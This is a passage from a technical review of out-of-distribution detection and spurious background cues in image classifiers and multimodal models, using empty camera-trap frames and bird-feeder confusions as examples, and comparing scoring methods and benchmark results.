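Li and colleagues found a similar jump when they compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures come from ImageNet-21k classes outside the standard 1,000. Among the most accurate models, those trained on ImageNet-21k were much better at giving these pictures low confidence, although their accuracy on standard ImageNet was almost the same as the others'. A general improvement would probably have raised accuracy too, so the result suggests that training on this particular content matters. The comparison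 doesn't separate the effect of training on pictures of feeders from the effect of having a label for them, because ImageNet-21k supplies both the pictures and the labels.

An experiment could test whether the label matters or only exposure to feeder images by training two networks with the same feeder photographs, labeled "bird feeder" for one and unlabeled for the other, for example in self-supervised training. If only the first network stopped classifying feeders as hummingbirds, the label would be responsible. A third network, trained on an equal number of extra photographs without feeders, would show how much of any improvement comes from more data alone.

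## Rejecting images by confidence or distance

A classifier that has only animal classes can still decline to name a species if a second rule decides when to discard its answer. The rule gives each image x a score S(x), which should be higher for familiar images, and compares it with a threshold λ:

keep the label if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise answer "unknown".

Choosing the threshold λ requires only images of the species the network was trained on. A researcher scores a few thousand of these images that the network has not seen and sets λ to the score that 95% of them reach. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between such detectors, notes that leaving the network unchanged avoids the cost and instability of retraining. The rule also rejects the 5% of animal images with the lowest scores, probably those in which the animal is distant, blurred or half-hidden.

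### Scores from logits and scores from features

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, p_K.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy score, so that low energy means a familiar image. Without the minus sign, the score is 2.3 for the empty wood, to which the fox, badger and hedgehog classifier gave logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers the score to −2.7, while the top probability stays at 73%. The energy score therefore uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, still uses softmax, but it first alters the pixels slightly to raise the top probability and divides the logits by a constant.

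Other scores compare the image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = −min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature list of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages, both individually and together. If the features vary independently, the expression is a sum of squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A small deviation then adds a lot to the sum if the feature hardly varies in training.

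The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features form one cloud around their average, and that all the clouds have the same shape. A nearest-neighbour score makes neither assumption. It measures the distance from the image's features to those of the closest training images. Using the distance to the fiftieth closest, for example, reduces the effect of one odd training image.

The Gram-matrix score also uses earlier layers of the network. For each layer, it multiplies the responses of every pair of feature detectors and adds up the products over the image. The resulting table, the Gram matrix, shows which patterns occur together, such as orange with thin dark lines. The score depends on how far the entries fall outside the range seen in training images of the predicted class.

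### Five scores on pictures without birds

Ming and colleagues compared these scores, except nearest neighbours, on their Waterbirds networks, which were trained with 70% of the birds on the expected background. The table gives the FPR95. The unrelated pictures are house numbers and two collections of other scenes.

| Score | Birdless land and water | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% | 47.5% |
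| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram matrix | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The two feature-based scores reject nearly all the unrelated pictures but still accept more than half of the birdless scenes. Mahalanobis may be no better than softmax on those scenes, since its advantage is only 5 points and the energy result varied by 13 points between training runs. The Gram score's 16-point advantage is more convincing, but it nearly disappeared on the hair-colour task, where the Gram score accepted 81.2% of bald men and softmax accepted 83.7%. The Gram score did best on digits with coloured backgrounds, where it accepted 4.3% of the cue-only images, compared with 43.0% for softmax.

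### Why distance catches a house number but misses a lake

The earlier example had an animal feature a and a background feature b. Both have a variance of 1 and a mean of 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. We now add a feature c that responds to printed strokes. In pictures of both kinds of bird, c has a mean of 0 and a variance of only 0.01. Since c does not help tell the birds apart, the best classifier gives it no weight. The table shows four invented images.

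| Image | a | b | c | Top probability | Squared distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% | 4 |
| Empty lake | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 95% | 1.25 |
| House number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 100.5 |

A confidence threshold of about 62% accepts 95% of the bird pictures, but it also accepts the house number. A limit of 7.8 on the squared distance accepts at least 95% of the bird pictures and rejects the house number, which is far beyond the limit. Almost all of the house number's distance comes from c, which the classifier ignores.

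The lake has no features unusual for a bird picture. The missing bird adds only 1 to its squared distance, while ordinary bird pictures have an average squared distance of 3 from their own class. If empty lakes vary in b and c as waterbird pictures do, the distance rule accepts about 97% of them and the confidence rule about 88%. Both rules also rank this lake above a real waterbird on land.

Ming and colleagues' plots of the features in the hair-colour task fit this account. Pictures of house numbers lay far from the training pictures, while pictures of bald men lay between the two hair classes and partly overlapped them.

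Distance can still work if the features respond strongly enough to the animal. If waterbirds averaged 3 on feature a and landbirds −3, the absence of a bird would add 9 to the squared distance, enough to reject the lake image.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring formula will not fix these errors. Scores from logits measure how uncertain the network is about which of its trained classes fits, and scores from features measure how unusual the features are. Neither score gives the probability that the image came from a different distribution than the training data.

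A low top probability may only mean that two trained labels fit, as when a blurred animal could be a fox or a badger. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs that fit several classes. The scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and be confident about pictures from outside its classes. Every logit-based score performed close to chance on the striped textures, although many of those pictures show zebras, so a confident "zebra" label is correct for them.

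The average FPR95 of over 60% covers three sets of unfamiliar pictures, so it does not depend on stripes. It was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and similar for the largest logit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread).

Combining several networks, or modelling the uncertainty in one network's weights, does not remove the problem. These methods treat an image as unfamiliar when plausible networks disagree about it. More training data makes the plausible networks more alike, so they disagree less, even though unfamiliar images remain just as common. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that this kind of detector got worse as the training set grew.

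It might seem better to model the training images directly and reject any image with a low probability density. Li and colleagues' objection is easiest to see with a single measurement x that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 for training images and on 2 for all others. An image with x = −3 is rare in training but about 3,000 times rarer elsewhere, so it very probably belongs to the training distribution. An image with x = 2 is 12 times as common in training as the first one, yet 7.4 times as common elsewhere as in training. A density threshold would reject the first image before the second. By Bayes' rule, what matters is

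P(x | other images) / P(x | training images),

and nobody can calculate the top half without knowing what the other images look like.

### How much error a better score could remove

Li and colleagues use the linear classifier they trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar pictures as an oracle, meaning that its AUROC stands in for the best possible score. They treat the gap between this AUROC and 1 as irreducible error caused by overlap in the features.

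Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, mostly because it gave weight to features that did not help. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that worked best against a particular set of unfamiliar pictures, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist pictures, so no one can choose the right features without knowing what kind of unfamiliar pictures will turn up.

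"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary, or one that used features from the earlier layers included in the Gram score, might separate some of the images the oracle confused.

Choosing features is also less of a problem for camera traps, because their owners know that many of the unfamiliar images will be empty frames and can collect thousands of them. However, fitting a score to empty frames is similar to training an "empty" class, and has the same risk of failing on frames unlike the examples.

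An ecologist may not want to reject every image outside the training distribution. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a network trained on daylight photographs that then receives infrared images taken at night. The infrared images look very different, but a known animal in one of them should still get its species label.

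### Unseen animals and better features

Detection improves as networks get better, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the largest-logit score had an FPR95 of 80.4% with a standard ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 network.

Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on Africa's "Big Five": buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino. They wanted a classifier that could warn people of these animals and ignore others. They kept the features of four existing networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each, using about 79,000 crops of the five species. For unfamiliar images, they used crops of impalas, zebras, cheetahs, giraffes, wildebeest and hippos, which they chose because these animals resemble the trained ones, as a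 cheetah's spots resemble a leopard's.

Features from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet gave the best results. With these features, AUROC was 0.744 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.751 for the energy score and 0.737 for nearest neighbours, so distance alone had no advantage. One method that Muthivhi and colleagues proposed accepts an image only if the classifier's label matches the class whose average features are closest. It reached 0.693, and a version with a graded score reached 0.801. GROOD, an older method that also uses class averages, did better than both at 0.824.

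The features from SpeciesNet did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.588. These scores are weak evidence about SpeciesNet itself. Muthivhi and colleagues had to convert its weights to another format and could not guarantee that the conversion was stable, and the classifier they built on it was poor even at naming the five animals it was trained on.

Huo and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the exercise with features from BioCLIP 2 and ten classes of African animals. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.931 and an FPR95 of 19.2%. Their new score was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.934 and an FPR95 of 14.9%. It combines the softmax probabilities with a second set of probabilities based on distance to the class averages. The score is a measure of how well the two sets agree, multiplied by a measure of how decisive each set is.

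The two studies used different classes and pictures, so the improvement from 0.744 to 0.931 is not due to the features alone. Huo and colleagues also removed very dark and very bright pictures, which are common in camera-trap data. BioCLIP 2 already covers a very large number of species, so the "unseen" animals were probably new only to the small classifier on top of it.

The best detector depended on the data. NNGuide, which adjusts a classifier's confidence by the distance to nearby training images, had an FPR95 of 28.7% with the African classes and 8.8% with a set of Swedish ones. PostMax had an FPR95 of 18.3% with the African classes and 58.5% with the Swedish ones. One would expect this from Li and colleagues' results on choosing features.

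Both wildlife studies tested only unseen animals, cropped with MegaDetector, so they do not show how often a confidence- or distance-based detector would reject a crop of bark. Bark could be easier to reject than a zebra because it has no fur or legs, but it may also look like the background in many training crops.

### Prototypes for animals on unusual backgrounds

The 2025 paper *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents SPROD, a distance score meant for training data that contain cues. It needs no labels for the backgrounds and works in three steps:

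1. It scales every training image's features to the same length and averages them within each class. These averages are the prototypes. If most waterbirds are on water, their prototype is closer to the waterbirds on water than to those on land.
2. It assigns each training image to the nearest prototype. Waterbirds that end up with the landbirds are probably the ones on land, so they get a prototype of their own.
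3. It moves each image to the closest prototype within its own class and recalculates the averages.

The score is the distance to the nearest prototype. In the example above, a waterbird on land was further from the waterbird class average than an empty lake was. If waterbirds on land had their own prototype, the bird would be close to that prototype, so a stricter threshold could still accept 95% of the birds.

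The tests used a pretrained ResNet-50 without further training and set the link between class and cue to the strongest available level. The table gives the FPR95 on five kinds of test image.

| Test pictures | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdless land and water | 87.9% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Bald men | 98.7% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| City and country scenes without the car | 97.3% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
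| Unseen animals on familiar backgrounds | 83.8% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 74.1% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 58.0% |

The first row is the strongest evidence that distance can reject a cue-only image. Plain nearest neighbours did just as well as the prototypes, however, so the prototypes explain little of the result. The features probably made the difference. Ming and colleagues trained their networks to separate waterbirds from landbirds, whereas this ResNet-50 used general-purpose features, which may separate a bird on a lake from a lake more clearly. In a direct comparison, further training on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially with distance scores. A park that fine-tunes a general network on its own species might therefore get better results by calculating distances with the original network.

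SPROD's refinements matter more in the scenes without cars, where there are two cues. Using distances rather than probabilities also helps. Applying softmax to SPROD's distances made detection much worse on the two-class datasets and somewhat worse on those with many classes.

The images in the last two rows are closer to ordinary photographs, and the results for them are much weaker. SPROD accepted 58% of the feeders, plants and other cue-only pictures in Spurious ImageNet, while three older scores accepted slightly fewer (52.6%, 54.7% and 57.5%). Neuhaus and colleagues selected those pictures because networks mislabelled them, so a random set of feeder pictures might be easier to reject. The pictures of unseen animals are not strictly cue-only, because a held-out species can resemble a trained one as well as share its background.

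### A harder benchmark in 2026

The best current detectors look quite good on older test sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The best score for each set had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 1.2% on a set of plant pictures. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best score for each set after seeing the results, and EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD.

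On the new benchmark, the best of the same 21 scores had an FPR95 of 65.0%. The benchmark's 655 pictures come from ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had checked the labels of all 50,000 pictures in that set and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept those that they could confidently assign to some other class. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

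The difficulty probably has two causes. More than half of the pictures show a close relative of the class they were originally labeled as, such as a different breed. The pictures also come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot use differences in how people gathered or processed the two sets.

Larger networks helped only moderately. The best FPR95 fell from 80.2% with a ResNet-50 to 64.4% with DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters. With 655 images, the margin of error is just under 4 percentage points.

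Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models such as CLIP, which compare an image with written class names. These models allow a score that uses extra names for things outside the trained classes:

S(x) = similarity to trained names / (similarity to trained names + similarity to extra names),

where each similarity is a sum of exponentials, as in softmax. Without extra names, the average FPR95 over eight models was 77.8%. It fell to 58.6% with about 19,600 names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of the trained classes, and to 13.8% when the list consisted of the correct names for the test pictures. The image features therefore contained most of the necessary information, and what was missing was the right list of alternatives. Names such as "tree bark" or "empty pond" might help in the same way with empty frames, but this benchmark cannot test that, because its annotators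 excluded pictures without an object.

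## Multimodal models that can answer that no animal is present

A multimodal language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. If the question is "Is there a bird in the image?" and the image shows an empty garden, the model can answer "no", which a classifier that has only animal labels cannot do. When a multimodal model wrongly answers "yes", the cause can't be a closed set of species labels, so these models are useful for testing the other explanations.

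These models also misread pictures in general, so a wrong "yes" doesn't have to come from a cue. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best one answered 65.6% of them correctly in at least one of three tries. To attribute a wrong "yes" to a cue, we need to compare pictures with and without the cue.

### Searching for the strongest cue

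Hosseini and colleagues automated this comparison with their program SpurLens. For each object, it works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object. Further questions to GPT-4 remove proposals that are part of the object, look too much like it or would be hard to detect.
2. An object detector called OWLv2 scores thousands of pictures for each remaining cue. None of these pictures should contain the object itself.
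3. The model under test gets three versions of the yes-or-no question about the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores, and about the same number with the lowest.
4. SpurLens subtracts the share of "yes" answers in the second group from the share in the first, and keeps the cue with the largest gap.

When the object was "bird", the strongest cue for the open model LLaVA-1.6 was "feeder", which raised its rate of false "yes" answers by 18.3 points. ImageNet classifiers similarly labelled feeders "hummingbird". The strongest cues for the other four models were a pond, a building, the sky and a bush, which raised the rate by 3.0 to 7.8 points. These pictures came from the animal group of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so they showed other animals. LLaVA was therefore reporting a bird in a picture of another animal, such as a cow, which is a different mistake from reporting a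 bird in a picture with no animals.

The table gives the false "yes" rates for 100 ImageNet classes. Only 29 are animals, so the last column shows the average gap for the animal classes alone, calculated from the class-by-class results.

| Model | Strongest cue present | Cue absent | Gap for animal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 19.9 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 9.2 points |
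| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 2.6 points |

The Qwen3.5 row contains a correction. The paper's summary lists 18.8% and 1.9% for this model on ImageNet, and 6.8% and 0.3% on COCO. But the paper's class-by-class gaps for the model average about 6.5 points on ImageNet and 16 on COCO, so the two pairs of figures were probably swapped.

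Qwen3.5 dates from February 2026 and the other four models from 2024. The animal gap is small for Qwen3.5 and two of the 2024 models, so age doesn't explain the differences.

### How much of the gap is luck

SpurLens tries many cues and reports the one with the largest gap, so that gap will tend to be large partly by chance. To measure this effect, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the pictures at random 16 times, kept the largest gap, and averaged the result over 16 repetitions. They did this only for the opposite mistake, where a model fails to recognise an object that is present. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 20.4 points without the strongest cue, compared with 10.6 points for the random rankings. On the ImageNet classes, the figures were 11.9 and 8.3. Chance could therefore account for half or more of these gaps. Where more than 16 cues survived the filters, the comparison may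 understate the effect of chance, since the largest of 30 random gaps will usually exceed the largest of 16.

There is no such baseline for false "yes" answers, but we can estimate one. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes" for 0.3% of random ImageNet pictures. If its rate were 0.3% whatever the picture showed, and SpurLens tried 16 irrelevant cues with 50 pictures in each group, the largest of the 16 gaps would average about 2 points. GPT-4o-mini's actual gap was clearly larger over all 100 classes, at 5.1 points, but not much larger for the animal classes, at 2.6 points.

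Some of the animal results also look like confusion between species. The pictures came from other ImageNet classes, many of them animals. For four of the five models, the strongest cue for "sturgeon" was "fish", so the pictures probably showed other fish. LLaVA's strongest cue for "hummingbird" was "petal", with a gap of 32.7 points, and the other classes include bees and butterflies, which people often photograph on flowers. The other four models had hummingbird gaps of 0.7 points or less. These small gaps don't rule out errors caused by feeders, because the sample may have contained very few feeders.

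A cleaner test used Spurious ImageNet, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already assembled from pictures that show only a cue, such as a feeder or a plant. They had not chosen the cues for their effect on multimodal models.

| Model | Cue-only pictures | Random ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |

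The cues therefore affect the models' answers, but the models still answer "no" for most of the pictures. A comparison with ImageNet classifiers would be unfair because the collection contains only pictures that some of those classifiers had mislabelled. The low error rates are still consistent with the idea that a model makes fewer errors of this kind when it can answer that no animal is present.

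The yes-or-no question might itself suggest the object, but it can't be the only cause of these errors. When Hosseini and colleagues instead asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, its descriptions included the absent object for 8.8% of the pictures with the strongest cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### Mountainsides, beads and baobabs

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched the much larger, web-scale dataset ReLAION-5B. One version of their method starts with misleading scenes suggested by a language model. The other generates a picture and adjusts it until the model under test answers "yes" when asked whether an object is present, while an object detector finds no sign of it. Both versions then look for real photographs similar to those scenes or pictures, keep the ones that fool the model but not the detector, and check whether the most similar photographs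 also fool the model.

For 380 objects and three models, this produced more than 950,000 pictures in over 19,000 groups. PaliGemma wrongly detected a ptarmigan, a mountain grouse, in pictures of bare mountainsides. This is a clear example of the habitat cue, because the pictures contained no animal that could be confused with a ptarmigan. PaliGemma also detected leopards in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues point out that "leopard beads" exist, but the beads in these pictures had no leopard pattern, so the link may have come from text. Pictures of baobab trees got a "yes" for "sausage", apparently because the two look alike.

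The detector made some mistakes. When the researchers checked ten pictures for each object, 5.2% of the pictures did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear. The method also collects only failures, so the size of the collection doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary photographs.

Many of the failures were specific to one model. Llama 3.2 answered "yes" for about 11% of the pictures that had fooled other models, and a large version of Qwen2-VL did so for 18%. Augustin and colleagues then took pictures that fooled both Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL, and had two people confirm that the object was missing. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of these pictures.

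For each object, PaliGemma was also trained to answer "no" to 200 misleading pictures without it and "yes" to 400 pictures containing it. Its accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, but its scores for captions and general questions about pictures fell slightly. This is the same remedy as training a classifier with empty frames, except that PaliGemma could already answer "no" before the training.

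### Removing the object from the picture

Hosseini and colleagues also removed objects by leaving out the small image patches that covered them, as Jain and colleagues had done with a vision transformer. Outlines drawn by people determined which patches to leave out. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still answered that the object was there in 35.3% of pictures with the strongest cue and 15.1% of pictures without that cue. For LLaVA, the rates were 40.0% and 16.4%.

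These rates are far higher than those for ordinary pictures without the object. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that pictures with missing patches are unfamiliar to the models. Traces of the object may also remain, such as a shadow or a second bird that nobody outlined. The method does seem to avoid object-shaped holes. When they blacked out a howler monkey, Qwen2-VL described the silhouette of an animal floating in the air, but when they removed the patches instead, it described branches and leaves and reported nothing wrong.

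When shown completely black pictures, Qwen2-VL answered "yes" to 5.5% of questions about COCO objects and Llama 3.2 to 4.0%, while LLaVA never did. A black picture contains no cue and nothing that resembles a bird, so these answers must come from the question or from the model's tendency to answer "yes".

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested often described images they had not been given, without expressing any uncertainty. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that this behaviour can be recognised from a model's internal activity, which might eventually help to detect it. A missing image differs from an image of an empty wood, but in both cases the model could give a correct answer and often doesn't.

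Cues in language, as well as in photographs, can affect a model's answer. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) attributes invented objects to overly strong links that models form between objects that often appear together in their training data.

### Warning the model about the background

A prompt can tell a multimodal model not to rely on a feeder as evidence of an animal. Hosseini and colleagues tested this prompt and several others on the Spurious ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "yes".

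| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority answer to three wordings | 8.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Warning about misleading backgrounds | 16.4% | 15.1% | 24.6% |
| Description of the picture first | 4.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Warning with a list of possible cues | 5.5% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 4.8% | 10.3% | 9.5% |

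The general warning made every model worse. It also included instructions to look for details that confirm the object's presence and not to ignore real objects, which may have made the models more likely to answer "yes".

First asking Qwen2-VL and LLaVA for a description cut their errors by more than half, but they then missed more real objects. In pictures without the usual surroundings, LLaVA recognised 72.0% of objects, down from 85.2%. The list of cues also lowered Llama 3.2's recognition rate in such pictures, from 84.7% to 63.2%. Only the majority vote improved both rates for all three models, and the improvements were small.

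Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting does not remove the reliance on cues. They trace part of the problem to the image features, because simple classifiers trained on Qwen2-VL's image features, without its language model, also recognised objects less well when the usual surroundings were missing. A prompt can't restore information that the features lack. Still, someone discarding empty camera-trap frames might accept a few more missed animals in return for half as many false detections.

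### When none of the listed answers is right

A multiple-choice question can limit a model to a closed label set even if it could otherwise answer freely. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) removed the correct option from some questions and found that most models at the time, including GPT-4V, had trouble withholding an answer. The prompt can list "None of the above" as an option or tell the model to give that answer when nothing fits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) found that the better method depends on the model.

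*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, which has since been extended to newer models. Its 22,831 questions are about objects, their properties and their positions in everyday scenes. Each question has four specific answers and "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. When "None of the above" was correct, Gemini-3-Flash chose it 51.8% of the time, Claude-Haiku-5.5 47.4% and GPT-5 38.4%.

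Adding a "None of the above" option is not enough if the model rarely chooses it. However, the wrong options in these questions are deliberately plausible. In one, the model has to reject "one sandwich" for a picture of a loaf of bread, which is closer to telling a fox from a dog than to noticing that a wood has no animals in it. People find the questions hard too. Five people chose "None of the above" in 67.5% of the cases where it was right, compared with 52.5% for the best model on the same questions, a difference of only six answers out of 40.

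Tong and colleagues also tried a cautious prompt on 20 open models, telling them to choose "None of the above" if the visual evidence was insufficient. On average, the models then chose it in 37.4% of the cases where it was right, up from 25.7%. They also chose it wrongly in 11.2% of the other cases, up from 5.2%. To find out whether the models had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

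d′ = z(rate when correct) − z(rate when wrong),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that merely chooses "None of the above" more readily raises both terms and leaves d′ about the same. The average d′ went from 1.15 to 1.02, so the prompt had made the models more cautious but no more discerning. A lower confidence threshold for an "empty" label would have the same limitation.

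When shown random noise instead of the pictures, the open models chose "None of the above" for only 54.1% of the questions, with rates ranging from 12.7% for VILA1.5 to 90.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. In one of its failures, Qwen2.5-VL answered that the sky was grey.

### Species models that choose from a list of names

CLIP and BioCLIP 2 don't need fixed classes either, since they choose the name most similar to the image from a list the user supplies. If the list contains only species, they will give a photo of an empty pond a species name, but the user can add "empty pond" to the list without any training.

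Suppose the scaled similarities for a picture of an empty pond are 24 for "heron" and 22 for "duck". The softmax function gives "heron" a probability of 88%. If "empty pond" is added as a label and scores 26, "heron" falls to 12%. If "empty pond" scores only 20, "heron" falls only to 87%, so the extra label helps only if the model has learned to match it with pictures of empty ponds.

CLIP's species labels depend on the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, sorted iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal by their surroundings. One version of CLIP correctly named 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

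Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds where this version did best and worst, which exaggerates its accuracy gaps. Accuracy still fell from 90.8% to 80.6% for a larger version that was trained on more carefully filtered data and was not used to choose the backgrounds. Larger networks shrank the gap, but more training pictures alone did not reliably do so. Every photograph contained an animal, so the test does not show whether a model would label snow alone "polar bear".

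Jeon and colleagues found that BioCLIP 2 named animals in camera-trap pictures more accurately than CLIP, with an average accuracy per species of 84.3% compared with 72.3%. This result also gives little evidence about empty frames. For the camera-trap test, *BioCLIP 2* (2025) used only collections with a separate label for each image, to avoid pictures that are labelled with an animal's name but show only its habitat. Excluding those pictures makes sense when measuring how well a model names animals, but they are needed to test whether it names animals that are absent. A researcher could run BioCLIP 2 on such frames twice, first with the local species list and then with "empty woodland" added, and count how many species labels disappear.
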